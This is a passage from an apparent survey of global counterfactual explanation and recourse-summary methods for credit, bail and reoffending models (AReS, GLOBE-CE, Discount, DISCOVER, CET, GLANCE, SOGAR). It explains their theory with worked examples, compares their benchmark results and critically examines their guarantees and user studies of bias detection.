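The procedure suits objectives that are submodular, which means they have diminishing returns. Coverage is submodular because a new rule may cover 50 more people when the summary is short, but fewer when it is long and other rules already cover some of them. Each rule changes the other three terms by a fixed amount, whatever other rules are in the summary, which also counts as submodular.

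For objectives like this with k limits of a suitable kind, Lee and colleagues proved that the result scores at least

1 ÷ (k + 2 + 1/k + ε)

times the best possible score, where ε is a small number that the user chooses. AReS has three limits, so k is 3 and the fraction is just under 1 ÷ 5.33, or about 0.19. Lakkaraju and Caruana, whose system had the same three limits, gave it as about one-fifth.

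Rawal and Lakkaraju used this to prove that if the model offers everyone recourse, and the search reaches at least a fraction ρ of the best score, then AReS gives wrong advice to at most 1 − ρ of the affected population. They don't put a number on this bound, but with ρ = 0.19 it is 1 − 0.19 = 0.81, so the advice could be wrong for up to about 81% of those people.

The proof of that limit assumes that the summary has a single rule and that only correctness is given weight. With 20 rules, the same calculation puts the bound on failures at about 16 times the size of the affected population, so it rules nothing out.

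The constants in the objective weaken the guarantee further. The constant in f₁ is the number of affected people times the maximum number of rules, so with a limit of 20 rules, each affected person contributes 20 points. An empty summary keeps all these points because it gives no wrong advice, and full coverage would add only one more point per person. If correctness and coverage have equal weight, the empty summary gets at least 20/21, or 95%, of the best possible score, so a guarantee of 19% of that score doesn't rule it out.

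The argument that the guarantee applies at all also has a gap. Lee and colleagues require each limit to be a matroid. In a matroid, whenever one permitted set of rules is smaller than another, some rule from the larger set can be added to the smaller one without breaking the limit. The limit of 10 subgroups doesn't meet this condition. Ten rules for ten different subgroups are allowed, and so are eleven rules that all concern one further subgroup, but adding any of the eleven to the ten would create an eleventh subgroup. Rawal and Lakkaraju state that all three limits are matroids, but they give the reasoning only for the limit on the number of rules.

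AReS may still give good advice, since local search often does much better than its worst case, but the evidence for this has to come from experiments.

### Tests on credit, bail and reoffending data

Rawal and Lakkaraju used three datasets. COMPAS, which the news organisation ProPublica collected, covers 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, each labelled as being at high or low risk of reoffending. The German credit data cover 1,000 loan applicants, and the bail data cover 18,876 defendants.

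No earlier method produced summaries, so they compared AReS with methods that find recourse for individuals. One was FACE, which searches for a path through real records. Another was the integer-programming method of Ustun and colleagues, called AR here, which works only on linear models. To use AR on other models, they adapted it in two ways. AR-LIME uses LIME to fit a linear approximation around each person, and AR-KMeans divides people into clusters and fits a logistic regression to each cluster.

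The table gives each method's success rate, followed in brackets by the average cost of the features that people had to change.

| Model and method | COMPAS | German credit | Bail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, AR-LIME | 99.40% (3.42) | 10.26% (5.08) | 92.23% (2.90) |
| Neural network, AR-KMeans | 57.76% (6.39) | 48.72% (2.50) | 87.98% (7.50) |
| Neural network, FACE | 73.71% (4.48) | 50.32% (2.48) | 91.37% (8.43) |
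| Neural network, AReS | 99.37% (2.83) | 78.23% (2.23) | 96.81% (2.45) |
| Random forest, AR-LIME | 65.88% (6.34) | 26.33% (3.32) | 90.46% (2.87) |
| Random forest, AR-KMeans | 60.48% (5.31) | 16.00% (4.02) | 92.03% (7.02) |
| Random forest, FACE | 62.38% (4.48) | 31.32% (1.35) | 92.37% (9.31) |
| Random forest, AReS | 72.43% (2.52) | 39.87% (1.09) | 97.11% (1.78) |
| Logistic regression, AR | 100% (5.41) | 100% (1.69) | 100% (8.07) |
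| Logistic regression, FACE | 98.22% (6.12) | 95.31% (2.08) | 94.37% (7.35) |
| Logistic regression, AReS | 99.53% (4.02) | 99.61% (1.28) | 100% (6.45) |

A list of at most 20 rules usually did better than methods that could tailor their answer to each person. Success rates levelled off at about 10 to 15 rules, so the summaries didn't need to be long. The success rates were also far above the worst case the theorem allows.

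The credit results are much weaker than the others. On the random forest, AReS's advice worked for only 39.87% of refused applicants, though this was still the best result of the four methods. It isn't clear whether AReS missed ways for applicants to get approved or whether many of them had none. An exact method such as MACE, the logic-based search described earlier, could have shown which was true, and one reviewer of Rawal and Lakkaraju's paper asked why they had left it out.

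The comparison also did not show the rival methods at their best. AR-LIME depends on a linear approximation, and its advice fails when that approximation is poor. On a five-layer neural network trained on the credit data, its success rate was 0%, compared with 83.02% for AReS. FACE returns real records that the model approves, so its low success rates presumably mean that it often found no route under the settings used.

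Rawal and Lakkaraju trained each model on half of the data and used the other half both to construct the rules and to score them. The results therefore show how well the rules describe the people whose data was used to construct them. This is a fair test of a description, but a manager deciding whether to use a model also wants to know how well the rules describe future applicants. In a later comparison, Furman and colleagues found that AReS generalised poorly.

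The costs are harder to interpret than the success rates, even apart from the random opinions they are based on. Each average includes only people for whom the advice worked, so a method that helps only the easiest cases can have a lower average cost than one that also helps difficult ones.

The logistic regression results aren't good evidence that AReS finds easier recourse than AR. AR finds the lowest-cost action for a linear model, yet AReS appears to achieve a lower average cost on all three datasets, for example 1.28 against 1.69 on credit. That should be almost impossible if both methods used the same costs and permitted the same actions. The reviewer who pointed this out suspected that AR had run with too coarse a grid of possible changes. AR may also have been minimising a different cost from the one in the table, such as the percentile measure Ustun and colleagues designed it for.

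### Whether people could see a planted bias

To test whether a summary helps auditors notice problems, Rawal and Lakkaraju built a bail model with a known racial bias. Nonwhite defendants had to change two features to get a better decision, while white defendants had to change only one. For instance, a white defendant might need only a job, while a nonwhite defendant would need both a job and property.

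Twenty-one people took part online. After a short tutorial, each saw either the AReS summary or one based on AR-LIME, then said whether the model was biased against a racial group and, if so, how. The researchers excluded one response because the two graders disagreed about it.

| | AReS summary | AR-LIME averages |
|---|---|---|
| Detected the bias | 90% | 20% |
| Described it correctly | 70% | 0% |

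Of those who saw the AR-LIME averages, 80% said that it was hard to determine whether the model was biased.

The gap is large even for so few people, but the set-up favoured AReS. One reviewer of Rawal and Lakkaraju's paper noted that the bias closely matched the kind of explanation that AReS produces. The biased model was a two-level set of rules, and AReS recovered it exactly, with a success rate of 100%, but few lenders or courts use a model that a dozen rules can reproduce perfectly.

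For the other group, Rawal and Lakkaraju averaged AR-LIME's individual answers within each racial group and found that the resulting summaries were wrong and misleading. So participants compared races using either a perfect description of the model or an incorrect one. The study shows that people can read an accurate AReS summary and find a bias in it, but it provides much less evidence about whether rules are a better format than another kind of accurate summary.

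The study also couldn't measure false alarms, because every participant saw a biased model. Someone who answered "yes" to everything would have got the first question right. AReS can cause false alarms, since its rules for two groups can differ when the groups have different records or when the search settles on a poor set of rules for one of them. Rawal and Lakkaraju warn that AReS may report biases that don't exist and miss ones that do, especially against groups with few people in the data. They recommend running it several times with different settings and candidate rules, and investigating any apparent bias by other means before acting on it.

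## Directions and distributions instead of fixed rules, 2022 to 2026

AReS can take hours to produce a summary, but a manager who wants to check a model after every round of training needs one within minutes. In 2022, Ley and colleagues at J.P. Morgan rebuilt AReS to find out why it was slow. A year later they proposed a different kind of summary, which gives a whole group one direction of change and lets the distance vary from person to person. Other researchers then stopped giving individual advice and asked how an entire population would have to change.

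### Speeding up AReS

AReS spends most of its running time on candidate rules, whose number can grow with the cube of the number of conditions that apriori lists. Reducing the number of candidates is risky because the summary is chosen from them, so it can't help an applicant whom no candidate helps. On the German credit data, a frequency threshold of 22% gave 119,708 candidates, which together could get 84% of refused applicants approved. Raising the threshold to 32.3% left far fewer candidates, which together could get only 27% approved.

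Numerical features make the problem worse. If AReS divides income into a few wide ranges, a rule may require an unrealistic jump from one range to the next. If it uses many narrow ranges, apriori takes far too long. The HELOC home-equity credit data contain only numerical features.

Ley and colleagues made four changes:

1. **Remove conditions that can't form a rule.** The inner "if" and the "then" must concern the same features, so a condition is useless there if no other condition on the list has the same combination of features.
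2. **Look for the "then" parts separately.** This is an alternative to the first change. For each pair of "if" parts, apriori runs again to find other values of the same features. It helped most with numerical data.
3. **Test only some of the candidates.** Testing all 119,708 took 300 seconds, but the ones tested in the first 5 seconds could already help 84% of applicants.
4. **Start the final search from the best candidates,** meaning those that help the most people.

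Within five minutes, the new version reached success rates that had taken the original 45 minutes on the German data and more than 18 hours on HELOC. Ley and colleagues later called it Fast AReS. The fourth change has a drawback for audits, because a rule for a small minority can't help many people and so is among the first to be removed.

### One direction, different distances

Even a fast search for fixed rules has to choose between asking too much of some people and leaving others refused. Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni (2023), in *GLOBE-CE*, avoided this choice by fixing only the direction of the change. A person with the record x moves to

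x′ = x + kδ

where δ is the same for everyone in the group and k is the smallest number that gets that person approved.

If the direction is "more income", Ana needs £10,000 more, Ben £22,000 and Cara £1,000. All three are then approved with an average increase of £11,000, compared with £22,000 for a single fixed increase and £14,000 for the two-rule summary in the previous section.

GLOBE-CE finds a direction as follows:

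1. Draw many random changes that all have the same cost.
2. Apply each one to the whole group and keep the one that flips the most decisions.
3. Stretch or shrink that change for each person, trying perhaps 1,000 multiples, and record the smallest that works.
4. If one direction isn't enough, add another that flips as many of the remaining decisions as possible.

Suppose each random change is one spread in size, using the spreads from the first section. Adding £12,000 to everyone's income gets Ana and Cara approved. Adding £2,000 to savings gets only Cara approved, and repaying up to £4,000 of debt gets nobody approved. The method therefore keeps the income change and scales it by 0.83 for Ana, 1.83 for Ben and 0.08 for Cara.

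The search needs only the model's outputs, but it takes many queries. One neural network in the tests rejected 4,334 HELOC applicants, so trying 1,000 multiples of a direction for each applicant takes over 4 million queries.

Using a single direction for everyone can require larger changes than necessary, depending on the shape of the decision boundary. For a flat boundary and straight-line distance, Ley and colleagues derived the exact direction that requires the smallest change, and it is the same for everybody. With each feature's change divided by that feature's spread, the best direction for the example lender is £18,000 more income, £1,000 more savings and £2,000 less debt. Ben needs exactly that, Ana needs 45% of it and Cara 5%. But Cara's share includes repaying £91 of debt, and she has none, so even the best shared direction can require a change that someone cannot make. When the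 boundary curves, the best direction can differ from person to person, which is the reason for allowing several.

### Turning directions into rules

A direction is harder to interpret for categories, because nobody can move 40% of the way from renting to owning a home. Models usually store a category as a one-hot encoding, which is a row of zeros with a single 1. If the order is renting, owning and living with family, a renter's row is (1, 0, 0). GLOBE-CE adds the change to this row and takes the largest entry as the new category.

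Let the direction be (0, 1, −1). A tenant's row becomes (1, k, −k), so the tenant turns into an owner once k exceeds 1. The row of a person living with family becomes (0, k, 1 − k), and that person turns into an owner once k exceeds 0.5. Owners stay owners. In general, if m is the category with the largest entry in δ, a person in category i moves to m when

k > 1 ÷ (δₘ − δᵢ)

Ley and colleagues proved two theorems from this. The first is that any direction is equivalent to a set of if/then rules with only one possible "then" for each categorical feature. The second is that, as k grows, the rules come into force in a fixed order and none drops out. A single direction therefore can't yield "buy" for some tenants and "move in with family" for others.

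The second theorem lets GLOBE-CE print a direction as a list of rules that builds up from top to bottom, called a cumulative rules chart. This is the chart for the German credit data, where each change of category has a cost of 1:

| Rule added | Newly approved | Their average cost | Approved so far | Average cost so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account status 2 becomes 4 | 33.5% | 1.00 | 33.5% | 1.00 |
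| Account status 3 becomes 4 | 2.5% | 1.00 | 36.0% | 1.00 |
| Account status 1 becomes 4 | 45.2% | 1.00 | 81.2% | 1.00 |
| Telephone 2 becomes 1 | 2.5% | 1.80 | 83.7% | 1.02 |
| Any other employment becomes 4 | 10.2% | 1.95 | 93.9% | 1.12 |

A manager can see at once that account status alone decides the outcome for about four in five refused applicants. The chart gives the categories only as codes, but if these follow the order in the dataset's documentation, account status 4 means having no checking account, and the telephone rule means giving up a telephone. Such rules are useful to someone inspecting the model but would be strange advice for an applicant.

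### Tests against AReS

Ley and colleagues compared the methods on four datasets and three kinds of model, including XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. They divided each numerical feature into ten equal ranges and counted a move to the next range, or to another category, as a cost of 1. The table gives success rates, followed in brackets by the average cost for the people whose decisions flipped.

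| Model and data | AReS | Fast AReS | GLOBE-CE, one direction | GLOBE-CE, three directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, COMPAS | 51% (2.31) | 64% (1.45) | 66% (1.53) | 70% (1.46) |
| Neural network, German credit | 73% (1.6) | 72% (1.43) | 85% (1.2) | 90% (1.1) |
| Neural network, card default | 7% (1.0) | 99.8% (4.2) | 98.5% (1.3) | 100% (1.1) |
| Neural network, HELOC | 5% (1.0) | 52% (5.5) | 93% (4.3) | 95% (3.8) |
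| XGBoost, COMPAS | 45% (1.9) | 83% (1.9) | 78% (1.8) | 91% (1.4) |
| XGBoost, German credit | 61% (1.5) | 65% (1.75) | 95% (1.02) | 83% (1.03) |
| XGBoost, card default | 11% (1.0) | 93% (2.3) | 96% (1.1) | 100% (0.7) |
| XGBoost, HELOC | 2% (1.0) | 28% (2.1) | 58% (2.4) | 80% (2.4) |
| Logistic regression, COMPAS | 79% (1.5) | 82% (1.7) | 83% (1.20) | 84% (1.18) |
| Logistic regression, German credit | 85% (1.3) | 85% (1.3) | 82% (1.2) | 91% (1.3) |
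| Logistic regression, card default | 31% (1.2) | 99% (2.1) | 100% (1.0) | 100% (1.0) |
| Logistic regression, HELOC | 5% (1.0) | 92% (1.6) | 100% (0.5) | 100% (0.5) |

GLOBE-CE had a higher success rate than Fast AReS in 9 of the 12 cases with one direction, and in all 12 with three. It took less than 13 seconds in every case, while Fast AReS took between 9 and 128 seconds and AReS often took close to three hours. The low costs of AReS on HELOC mean little, because it helped only the few people who were easiest to help.

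A single random draw of directions can affect the results considerably. With XGBoost on the German data, three directions did worse than one. Adding a direction never takes recourse away from anyone, so the two runs must have started from different directions. For the neural network on COMPAS, one direction reached 66% and three reached 70%, both with a cost limit of 10. The single direction therefore missed some people who had recourse within that limit, although Ley and colleagues attribute its shortfall to people who had none.

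The comparison put AReS at a disadvantage. Ley and colleagues drew its subgroups from the whole list of conditions, which makes the search much larger than when a user picks the subgroups. They also left out some of the repeated rounds and swaps in the search because they had found that these added little. Still, their version got 73% for the neural network on the German data, not far below the 78% that Rawal and Lakkaraju had reported.

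Later comparisons by other groups mostly produced the same ranking. Furman and colleagues, who developed none of these summary methods, found success rates at or near 100% for GLOBE-CE and only moderate ones for AReS. When Kavouras and colleagues trained their own models, however, one direction for XGBoost on HELOC helped 30% of refused applicants instead of 58%.

### How a poor summary can invent or hide a bias

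When an auditor uses a summary to look for recourse bias, meaning a higher cost or a lower chance of recourse for one group, the findings depend on the summary's success rates and costs. Rawal and Lakkaraju had warned that a poor search in AReS can show a bias that doesn't exist or hide a real one. A poor direction can do the same, because it overstates the change one group needs.

Leaving out people for whom the search finds no recourse causes the same errors. Suppose Ana is in one group and Ben and Cara are in another. Ana needs an increase of £10,000, Ben £22,000 and Cara £1,000. If the search stops at £10,000, it finds no recourse for Ben, so the average cost is £10,000 for Ana's group and £1,000 for the other, and Ana's group seems worse off. Without the limit, the second group's average is £11,500, and Ana's group seems better off. An auditor therefore has to read each average together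 with the success rate.

Ley and colleagues recommend using the same random directions for both groups, so that the random draw can't create a difference between them. An auditor can also apply each group's best direction to the other group, to see how far each group would have to move to make the same kind of change.

Ley and colleagues tested the effect on 24 people with a background in machine learning, half of whom saw summaries from AReS and half from GLOBE-CE. Seven people failed a question that checked whether they understood the concepts. After removing those seven and making the groups equal in size, the researchers analysed 16 responses, eight for each method.

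The first model was a decision tree with these rules:

| Group | Change required | Cost | Share of refused people who use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Get a job and property | 2 | 90% |
| Men | Get healthcare | 1 | 10% |
| Women | Get a job, property and savings | 3 | 10% |
| Women | Get healthcare | 1 | 90% |

The rules are stricter for women, but most women who are refused can take the easy route. The average cost is 1.9 for men and 1.2 for women, so the recourse bias is against men. Seven of the eight people in each group said there was a bias. All seven in the GLOBE-CE group described it correctly, and nobody in the AReS group did.

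However, both groups saw the same rules, and only the GLOBE-CE group also saw the costs and shares. The result is good evidence that auditors need those two columns, but not that directions are better than rules, because an AReS summary could include the same figures.

In the second test, the methods produced their own summaries. The model had a flat boundary and made recourse harder for an invented group of foreign workers in the HELOC data. With GLOBE-CE, five of eight people noticed the bias and four described it correctly, while with AReS one noticed it and none described it correctly. This is a better test of the methods, but it used the conditions that suit GLOBE-CE best. One direction is enough for a flat boundary, and AReS handles numerical features, which this test used, badly.

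### Is a direction really one action?

Kavouras and colleagues, who developed the rival method GLANCE, object that GLOBE-CE only appears to give a short answer. To act on a direction, each person also needs a distance, and every distinct distance makes a separate action. Ana, Ben and Cara share the direction "more income", but each needs a different increase, so they have three actions, the same three that a list of individual answers would contain. Kavouras and colleagues call these "micro-actions" and point out that there can be as many of them as people.

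They also draw a case with two people whose lowest-cost actions point in different directions. The best shared direction gives two actions, one per person, and each has a higher cost than that person's lowest-cost action. A list of the two lowest-cost actions would be just as short, at a lower cost to each person.

They found that, with logistic regression, GLOBE-CE produced an average of 545 distinct actions on census income data and 513 on HELOC. When they limited it to four distances, the average cost rose from 1.2 to 2.7 on the census data. With XGBoost on the card-default data, the average cost rose from about 1 to 21.

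Whether this counts against GLOBE-CE depends on what the summary is for. A manager who wants to understand the model needs only one direction and a chart of the distances, not a list of 545 actions. The difference between one applicant needing £10,000 and another needing £10,100 doesn't matter to that reader. Ley and colleagues themselves argue that people can understand a range of distances much more easily than a range of directions. With categorical features, the number of actions is small anyway. Kavouras and colleagues counted an average of between 1.5 and 4.2 on the German data.

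The objection is stronger if the lender wants to announce terms that apply to everyone, because it then has to choose a few fixed amounts. If it allows only two distances along the income direction, it has to tell Ana and Cara to earn £10,000 more and Ben to earn £22,000 more. The average is £14,000, the same as with two fixed rules, so the direction no longer has an advantage. Kavouras and colleagues accept that GLOBE-CE solves a different problem from theirs, so their four-distance test shows how it performs as a source of fixed actions but doesn't test how well it describes a model.

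### Moving a whole distribution

Some questions about a model concern a whole population rather than individuals. *Distributional Counterfactual Explanations With Optimal Transport* (Cao, Nilsson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a shop whose model predicts customers' spending from the discounts and recommendations they receive. The shop wants to know how the distribution of its discounts would have to change for predicted spending to follow a different distribution, without departing too far from what it does now.

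A distributional counterfactual answers this with an altered set of inputs. The model's outputs for the new set must be close to a target distribution, and the new set must be close to the old one. Cao and colleagues measure closeness with the squared Wasserstein distance, which for single numbers is

W²(y, y*) = ∫₀¹ (F_y⁻¹(q) − F_y*⁻¹(q))² dq

Here F⁻¹(q) is the value below which a share q of the numbers lies. For two lists of equal length, the distance is the average squared difference between values of the same rank. The three applicants score 28, 40 and 49. If the lender wants scores of 40, 50 and 60, the differences are 12, 10 and 11, and the distance is 121.7. For records with several features, the method computes many random weighted sums of the features, compares the two sets by rank on each sum and averages the results.

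Pairing by rank ignores who has which record. If Ana and Ben swapped incomes, savings and debts, the set of records would be the same and the distance would be zero, although both their lives would have changed a great deal. When the distance is small, the population looks much the same, but its members may still have a lot to do. The target can also leave people refused, as the score of 40 does here.

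The solver that Cao and colleagues built, Discount, minimises

(1 − η) × distance between inputs + η × distance between outputs and target

The method follows gradients and adjusts η as it goes to give more weight to whichever distance is over its limit. Because the records are only a sample, it also computes an upper confidence bound for each distance and returns an answer only if both bounds are within the limits the user set.

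The table below compares the methods on the HELOC data with a neural network. The last column is the AReS measure of cost, which counts steps between ranges.

| Method | Success rate | Distance between old and new inputs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AReS | 2% | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| GLOBE-CE | 96% | 8.52 | 3.35 |
| DiCE | 80% | 0.32 | 18.41 |
| Discount | 98% | 0.20 | 22.87 |

Among the methods that helped most people, Discount kept the population closest to its original distribution, because that is what it optimises. But its recourse cost was nearly seven times that of GLOBE-CE, so it is poorly suited to advising individuals. GLOBE-CE shifts the whole population because it moves everybody in the same direction. In one test on COMPAS, it shifted the average time served by 1,729%, which suggests that the run did not limit changes to a realistic range.

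Cao and colleagues also took 100 German credit records and set a target typical of very safe customers. Discount lowered the average predicted risk from 31.3% to 17.5% while keeping the distribution of each feature recognisably similar. A lender could use such a result to see what a safer set of customers would look like according to its model, but not to identify which applicants should change.

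### A solver for models without gradients

Discount can't handle tree-based models such as XGBoost, which have no useful gradients. Gu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *DISCOVER*, kept the same objective and confidence bounds but replaced the gradient steps with a search:

1. Calculate how much each record contributes to the objective. The contributions add up exactly to the total.
2. Select the few records that contribute most.
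3. Generate many altered versions of those records and leave all the others alone. The changes are random but lean towards the original population, a direction that depends only on the records and not on the model.
4. Keep the version with the lowest total, or the current one if none is better, and repeat.

Editing only a few records at a time made the search steadier. On COMPAS, editing three records per round gave smooth progress, while editing ten caused large swings and a worse final result.

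Gu and colleagues tested DISCOVER on three tree-based models. This table gives the distance between the outputs and their target, followed in brackets by the distance between the old and new inputs:

| Data | AReS | GLOBE-CE | DiCE | DISCOVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.499 (0.017) | 0.248 (0.354) | 0.238 (0.067) | 0.141 (0.059) |
| HELOC | 0.518 (0.001) | 0.114 (6.663) | 0.232 (0.070) | 0.160 (0.051) |
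| German credit | 0.668 (0.003) | 0.361 (0.030) | 0.364 (0.012) | 0.229 (0.012) |

Gu and colleagues write that DISCOVER came closest to the target in every such setting, but by their own figures GLOBE-CE came closer on HELOC. GLOBE-CE moved the inputs about 130 times as far, however, so DISCOVER still offers the better balance. DISCOVER's changes were again demanding for individuals, with an average AReS cost of 6.9 on the German data, compared with 0.9 for GLOBE-CE.

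Gu and colleagues limit how many records can be edited in each round, and call this limit an intervention budget. The selected records change from round to round, so the final population can differ from the original in many more records than the budget allows at once. A lender or government may therefore have to help more than a few people to reach the target.

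## Dividing the population into groups with one action each, 2022 to 2026

A lender that wants to publish fixed terms must decide which action each person gets. AReS doesn't always settle this, since a person can match several of its rules or none, and GLOBE-CE gives each person their own distance. From 2022, researchers developed methods that divide the refused population into groups and choose one action for each group.

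### Counterfactual explanation trees

Kanamori, Takagi and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanation Trees* (CET), formed the groups with a decision tree. The tree sorts people by simple conditions on their features into end points called leaves. Each person reaches exactly one leaf, and everyone in a leaf gets the same action. A tree with a single condition, an income below £35,000, would reproduce the earlier two-rule summary, with £22,000 more for Ben and £10,000 more for Ana and Cara.

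According to Chatzis and colleagues, who later built on CET, Kanamori and colleagues proved that a single action for everyone can be arbitrarily costly. If Ben owed another £100,000, a shared increase in income would have to be £122,000. Ana and Cara would also have to earn that much more, although their own records had not changed.

Kanamori and colleagues also proved that dividing a group further never makes the best possible summary worse, because both halves can keep the old action. But a search may not find the best summary. In tests by Kavouras and colleagues on the COMPAS data, a method called Group-CF got everyone approved with either four or eight actions, but the average cost was 4.5 with four and 5.7 with eight.

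CET looks for a good tree by local search with an element of chance, and chooses actions that minimise

cost + γ × failures

where γ is a weight that the user sets. Suppose the cost is the extra income in thousands of pounds and γ is 20. Telling Ben to earn £1,000 more leaves him refused and adds 1 + 20 = 21 to the total. Telling him to earn £22,000 more gets him approved but adds 22, so the method would leave him refused. With γ at 22, the totals would be 23 and 22, and it would get him approved. Few users could say in advance which of these weights they wanted.

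CET is also slow. Kavouras and colleagues ran it on Adult, a set of about 30,000 US census records used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and it had produced no result after 20 hours.

T-CREx, which Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues published in 2024, also assigns counterfactuals with a tree. Chatzis and colleagues say it puts simple answers ahead of successful ones and sets no limits on what people can change. In their tests, its advice worked for between 1% and 43% of people, depending on the data, model and settings.

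Other researchers look for one counterfactual change that a whole group can share. Warren and colleagues developed Group-CF to flip as many decisions as possible, which sometimes requires large changes, and also tested it on people. Carrizosa and colleagues instead use exact optimisation methods to find changes for groups.

### How GLANCE merges groups

GLANCE has two versions. C-GLANCE produces a short list of actions, and each person takes the easiest one that works for them. T-GLANCE assigns actions by group, as CET does.

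Even choosing the best few actions from a fixed list is hard. Kavouras and colleagues proved this by treating each action as the set of people it gets approved. Picking four actions that help the most people is then a well-known problem, maximum coverage, for which no fast exact method is known. C-GLANCE therefore takes a shortcut:

1. Divide the refused people into many small clusters of similar people.
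2. Generate several different actions for the average member of each cluster. In the main tests, the random version of DiCE did this.
3. Merge the two clusters that are closest, and pool their actions. Repeat until only the chosen number of clusters is left.
4. In each remaining cluster, keep the action that gets the most members approved.

The closeness of two clusters in step 3 is the distance between their average members plus the distance between their average actions. The second part matters because people with similar records can need quite different changes. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara each start in their own cluster, with the increase in income that they need as the only action. With each difference divided by the feature's spread, the distances are:

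| Pair | Between records | Between actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Cara | 2.42 | 0.75 | 3.17 |
| Ana and Ben | 3.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| Ben and Cara | 2.42 | 1.75 | 4.17 |

Cara's record is equally close to Ana's and Ben's, so the choice of which pair to merge depends on their actions. Cara's small increase is closer to Ana's than to Ben's, so C-GLANCE merges Ana and Cara and keeps the £10,000 increase, which works for both. Ben keeps his £22,000 increase.

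T-GLANCE starts with everyone in one group and splits it by one feature at a time, choosing splits by how they affect the success rate. It gives the two new groups equal weight when averaging their success rates, whatever their sizes. An auditor can restrict the splits to certain features, such as sex and age, to compare the actions that different groups need.

Neither version uses cost to make the final choice of action. Cost affects the result only through which actions the generator proposes earlier.

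### GLANCE's tests with four actions

Kavouras and colleagues limited every method to four actions or the nearest equivalent, such as four distances along one GLOBE-CE direction. They used five datasets and three kinds of model to compare GLANCE with five other methods: CET, Group-CF, Fast AReS, GLOBE-CE with one direction, and GLOBE-CE with several. CET failed on Adult, which left 72 comparisons for each version of GLANCE. They then counted how often one method dominated another on success rate and average cost, using the same definition of dominance as for MOC.

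| Rival | Comparisons | C-GLANCE dominated | C-GLANCE was dominated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast AReS | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| CET | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Group-CF | 15 | 9 | 0 |
| GLOBE-CE, one direction | 15 | 11 | 0 |
| GLOBE-CE, several directions | 15 | 12 | 1 |
| All | 72 | 39 | 1 |

The one loss was narrow, with a success rate of 99.94% against 99.96% and an average cost of 11.2 against 11.1. T-GLANCE dominated the other methods in 30 comparisons and was dominated in 2.

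In the other 32 comparisons, C-GLANCE scored better on one measure and worse on the other. Fourteen of these were against Fast AReS, which had low costs because it helped few people, often fewer than one in five. When Kavouras and colleagues let C-GLANCE stop at a lower success rate, it could beat Fast AReS on both measures. On the HELOC home-equity data with a neural network, for example, C-GLANCE got 21% of people approved at an average cost of 0.11, against 12% at 1.03 for Fast AReS.

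C-GLANCE got at least 95% of people approved in every setting, but its costs are less impressive. Cost is measured in steps of a tenth of a feature's range, and on HELOC it averaged 11 steps with the neural network and 20 with XGBoost. Replacing DiCE with a generator that randomly changes the three most important features reduced these averages to 2.5 and 9.6, but the success rates fell to 94% and 83%. Getting the last few people approved can therefore make the advice much more demanding for everyone else.

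The way Kavouras and colleagues ran some competing methods may have worsened those methods' results. They found the published instructions for Group-CF ambiguous and wrote their own version, and they replaced the commercial solver in CET with a different one. They also limited GLOBE-CE to four distances, a limit the original method does not have, as the previous section explained.

### Every best trade-off for a small tree

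In May 2026, Chatzis and colleagues published SOGAR, which removes the need to choose γ in advance. It finds every summary that no other tree of the same maximum depth dominates. The user picks one from this Pareto front after seeing the cost of each summary's actions and how many people would still be refused.

SOGAR first lists every permitted action that changes up to three features, applies each one to every refused person, and stores the cost and whether it worked. This can mean more than 100,000 actions per person. The search then works upwards from the leaves:

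1. For each possible leaf, find the actions that no other action dominates on total cost and number of failures.
2. For each possible split, add each option on one side to each option on the other.
3. Discard every combination that another one dominates, and repeat for the next level of the tree.

Suppose the only actions are to earn £1,000, £10,000 or £22,000 more, and the tree again separates people with incomes below £35,000. Ben's leaf has two options worth keeping, a £1,000 increase that fails and a £22,000 increase that works. For Ana and Cara, a £1,000 increase for each helps only Cara, while £10,000 each gets both approved. The combinations are:

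| Increase for Ben | Increase for Ana and Cara | Total increase | Still refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1,000 | £1,000 each | £3,000 | Ana and Ben |
| £1,000 | £10,000 each | £21,000 | Ben |
| £22,000 | £1,000 each | £24,000 | Ana |
| £22,000 | £10,000 each | £42,000 | Nobody |

SOGAR discards the third combination because the one above it also leaves one person refused and has a lower total. It can safely discard poor options early because the totals for the leaves are added together, so an option that is worse for Ben's leaf stays worse whatever happens in the other leaf. This technique is called dynamic programming, and SOGAR uses an existing framework, STreeD, for the search.

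The guarantee covers trees of the chosen depth, with binned numerical features and actions from the list. By default, each leaf must also contain at least 50 people, or 500 on the Adult dataset. A minority of 400 people on Adult therefore can't have its own action, even if it needs one very different from everyone else's.

### SOGAR's results

Chatzis and colleagues compared SOGAR with five other methods on Adult, German credit, a bank's marketing records and data on employees who may leave their jobs. The models were a neural network and two that add up the outputs of many small trees, XGBoost and LightGBM. They measured an action's cost as the largest percentile shift it made on any feature, as Ustun and colleagues did in their audits.

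The table gives success rates, with average costs in brackets. A dash means no result within an hour. For T-CREx, the table shows the setting that produced more results, and for SOGAR, the tree with the lowest sum of average cost and failure rate.

| Data and model | CET | AReS | GLOBE-CE | GLANCE | T-CREx | SOGAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees, neural network | 90% (0.30) | 77% (0.23) | >99% (0.81) | >99% (0.54) | 23% (0.35) | >99% (0.05) |
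| Employees, XGBoost | 83% (0.40) | 3% (0.02) | 100% (0.75) | 98% (0.56) | 28% (0.33) | 98% (0.23) |
| Employees, LightGBM | 42% (0.26) | 56% (0.44) | 99% (0.79) | 92% (0.62) | 20% (0.37) | 93% (0.30) |
| German credit, neural network | 56% (0.04) | 61% (0.17) | 99% (0.91) | >99% (0.47) | 22% (0.53) | 100% (0.02) |
| German credit, XGBoost | 75% (0.12) | 87% (0.41) | 75% (0.92) | >99% (0.50) | 25% (0.40) | 98% (0.09) |
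| German credit, LightGBM | 69% (0.13) | 35% (0.19) | 77% (0.91) | >99% (0.52) | 28% (0.44) | 97% (0.11) |
| Bank, neural network | 40% (0.27) | – | 96% (0.87) | >99% (0.65) | – | 71% (0.17) |
| Bank, XGBoost | 76% (0.51) | – | 99% (0.91) | 97% (0.69) | 1% (0.32) | 74% (0.21) |
| Bank, LightGBM | 99% (0.60) | 20% (0.36) | >99% (0.92) | >99% (0.71) | 34% (0.38) | 94% (0.19) |
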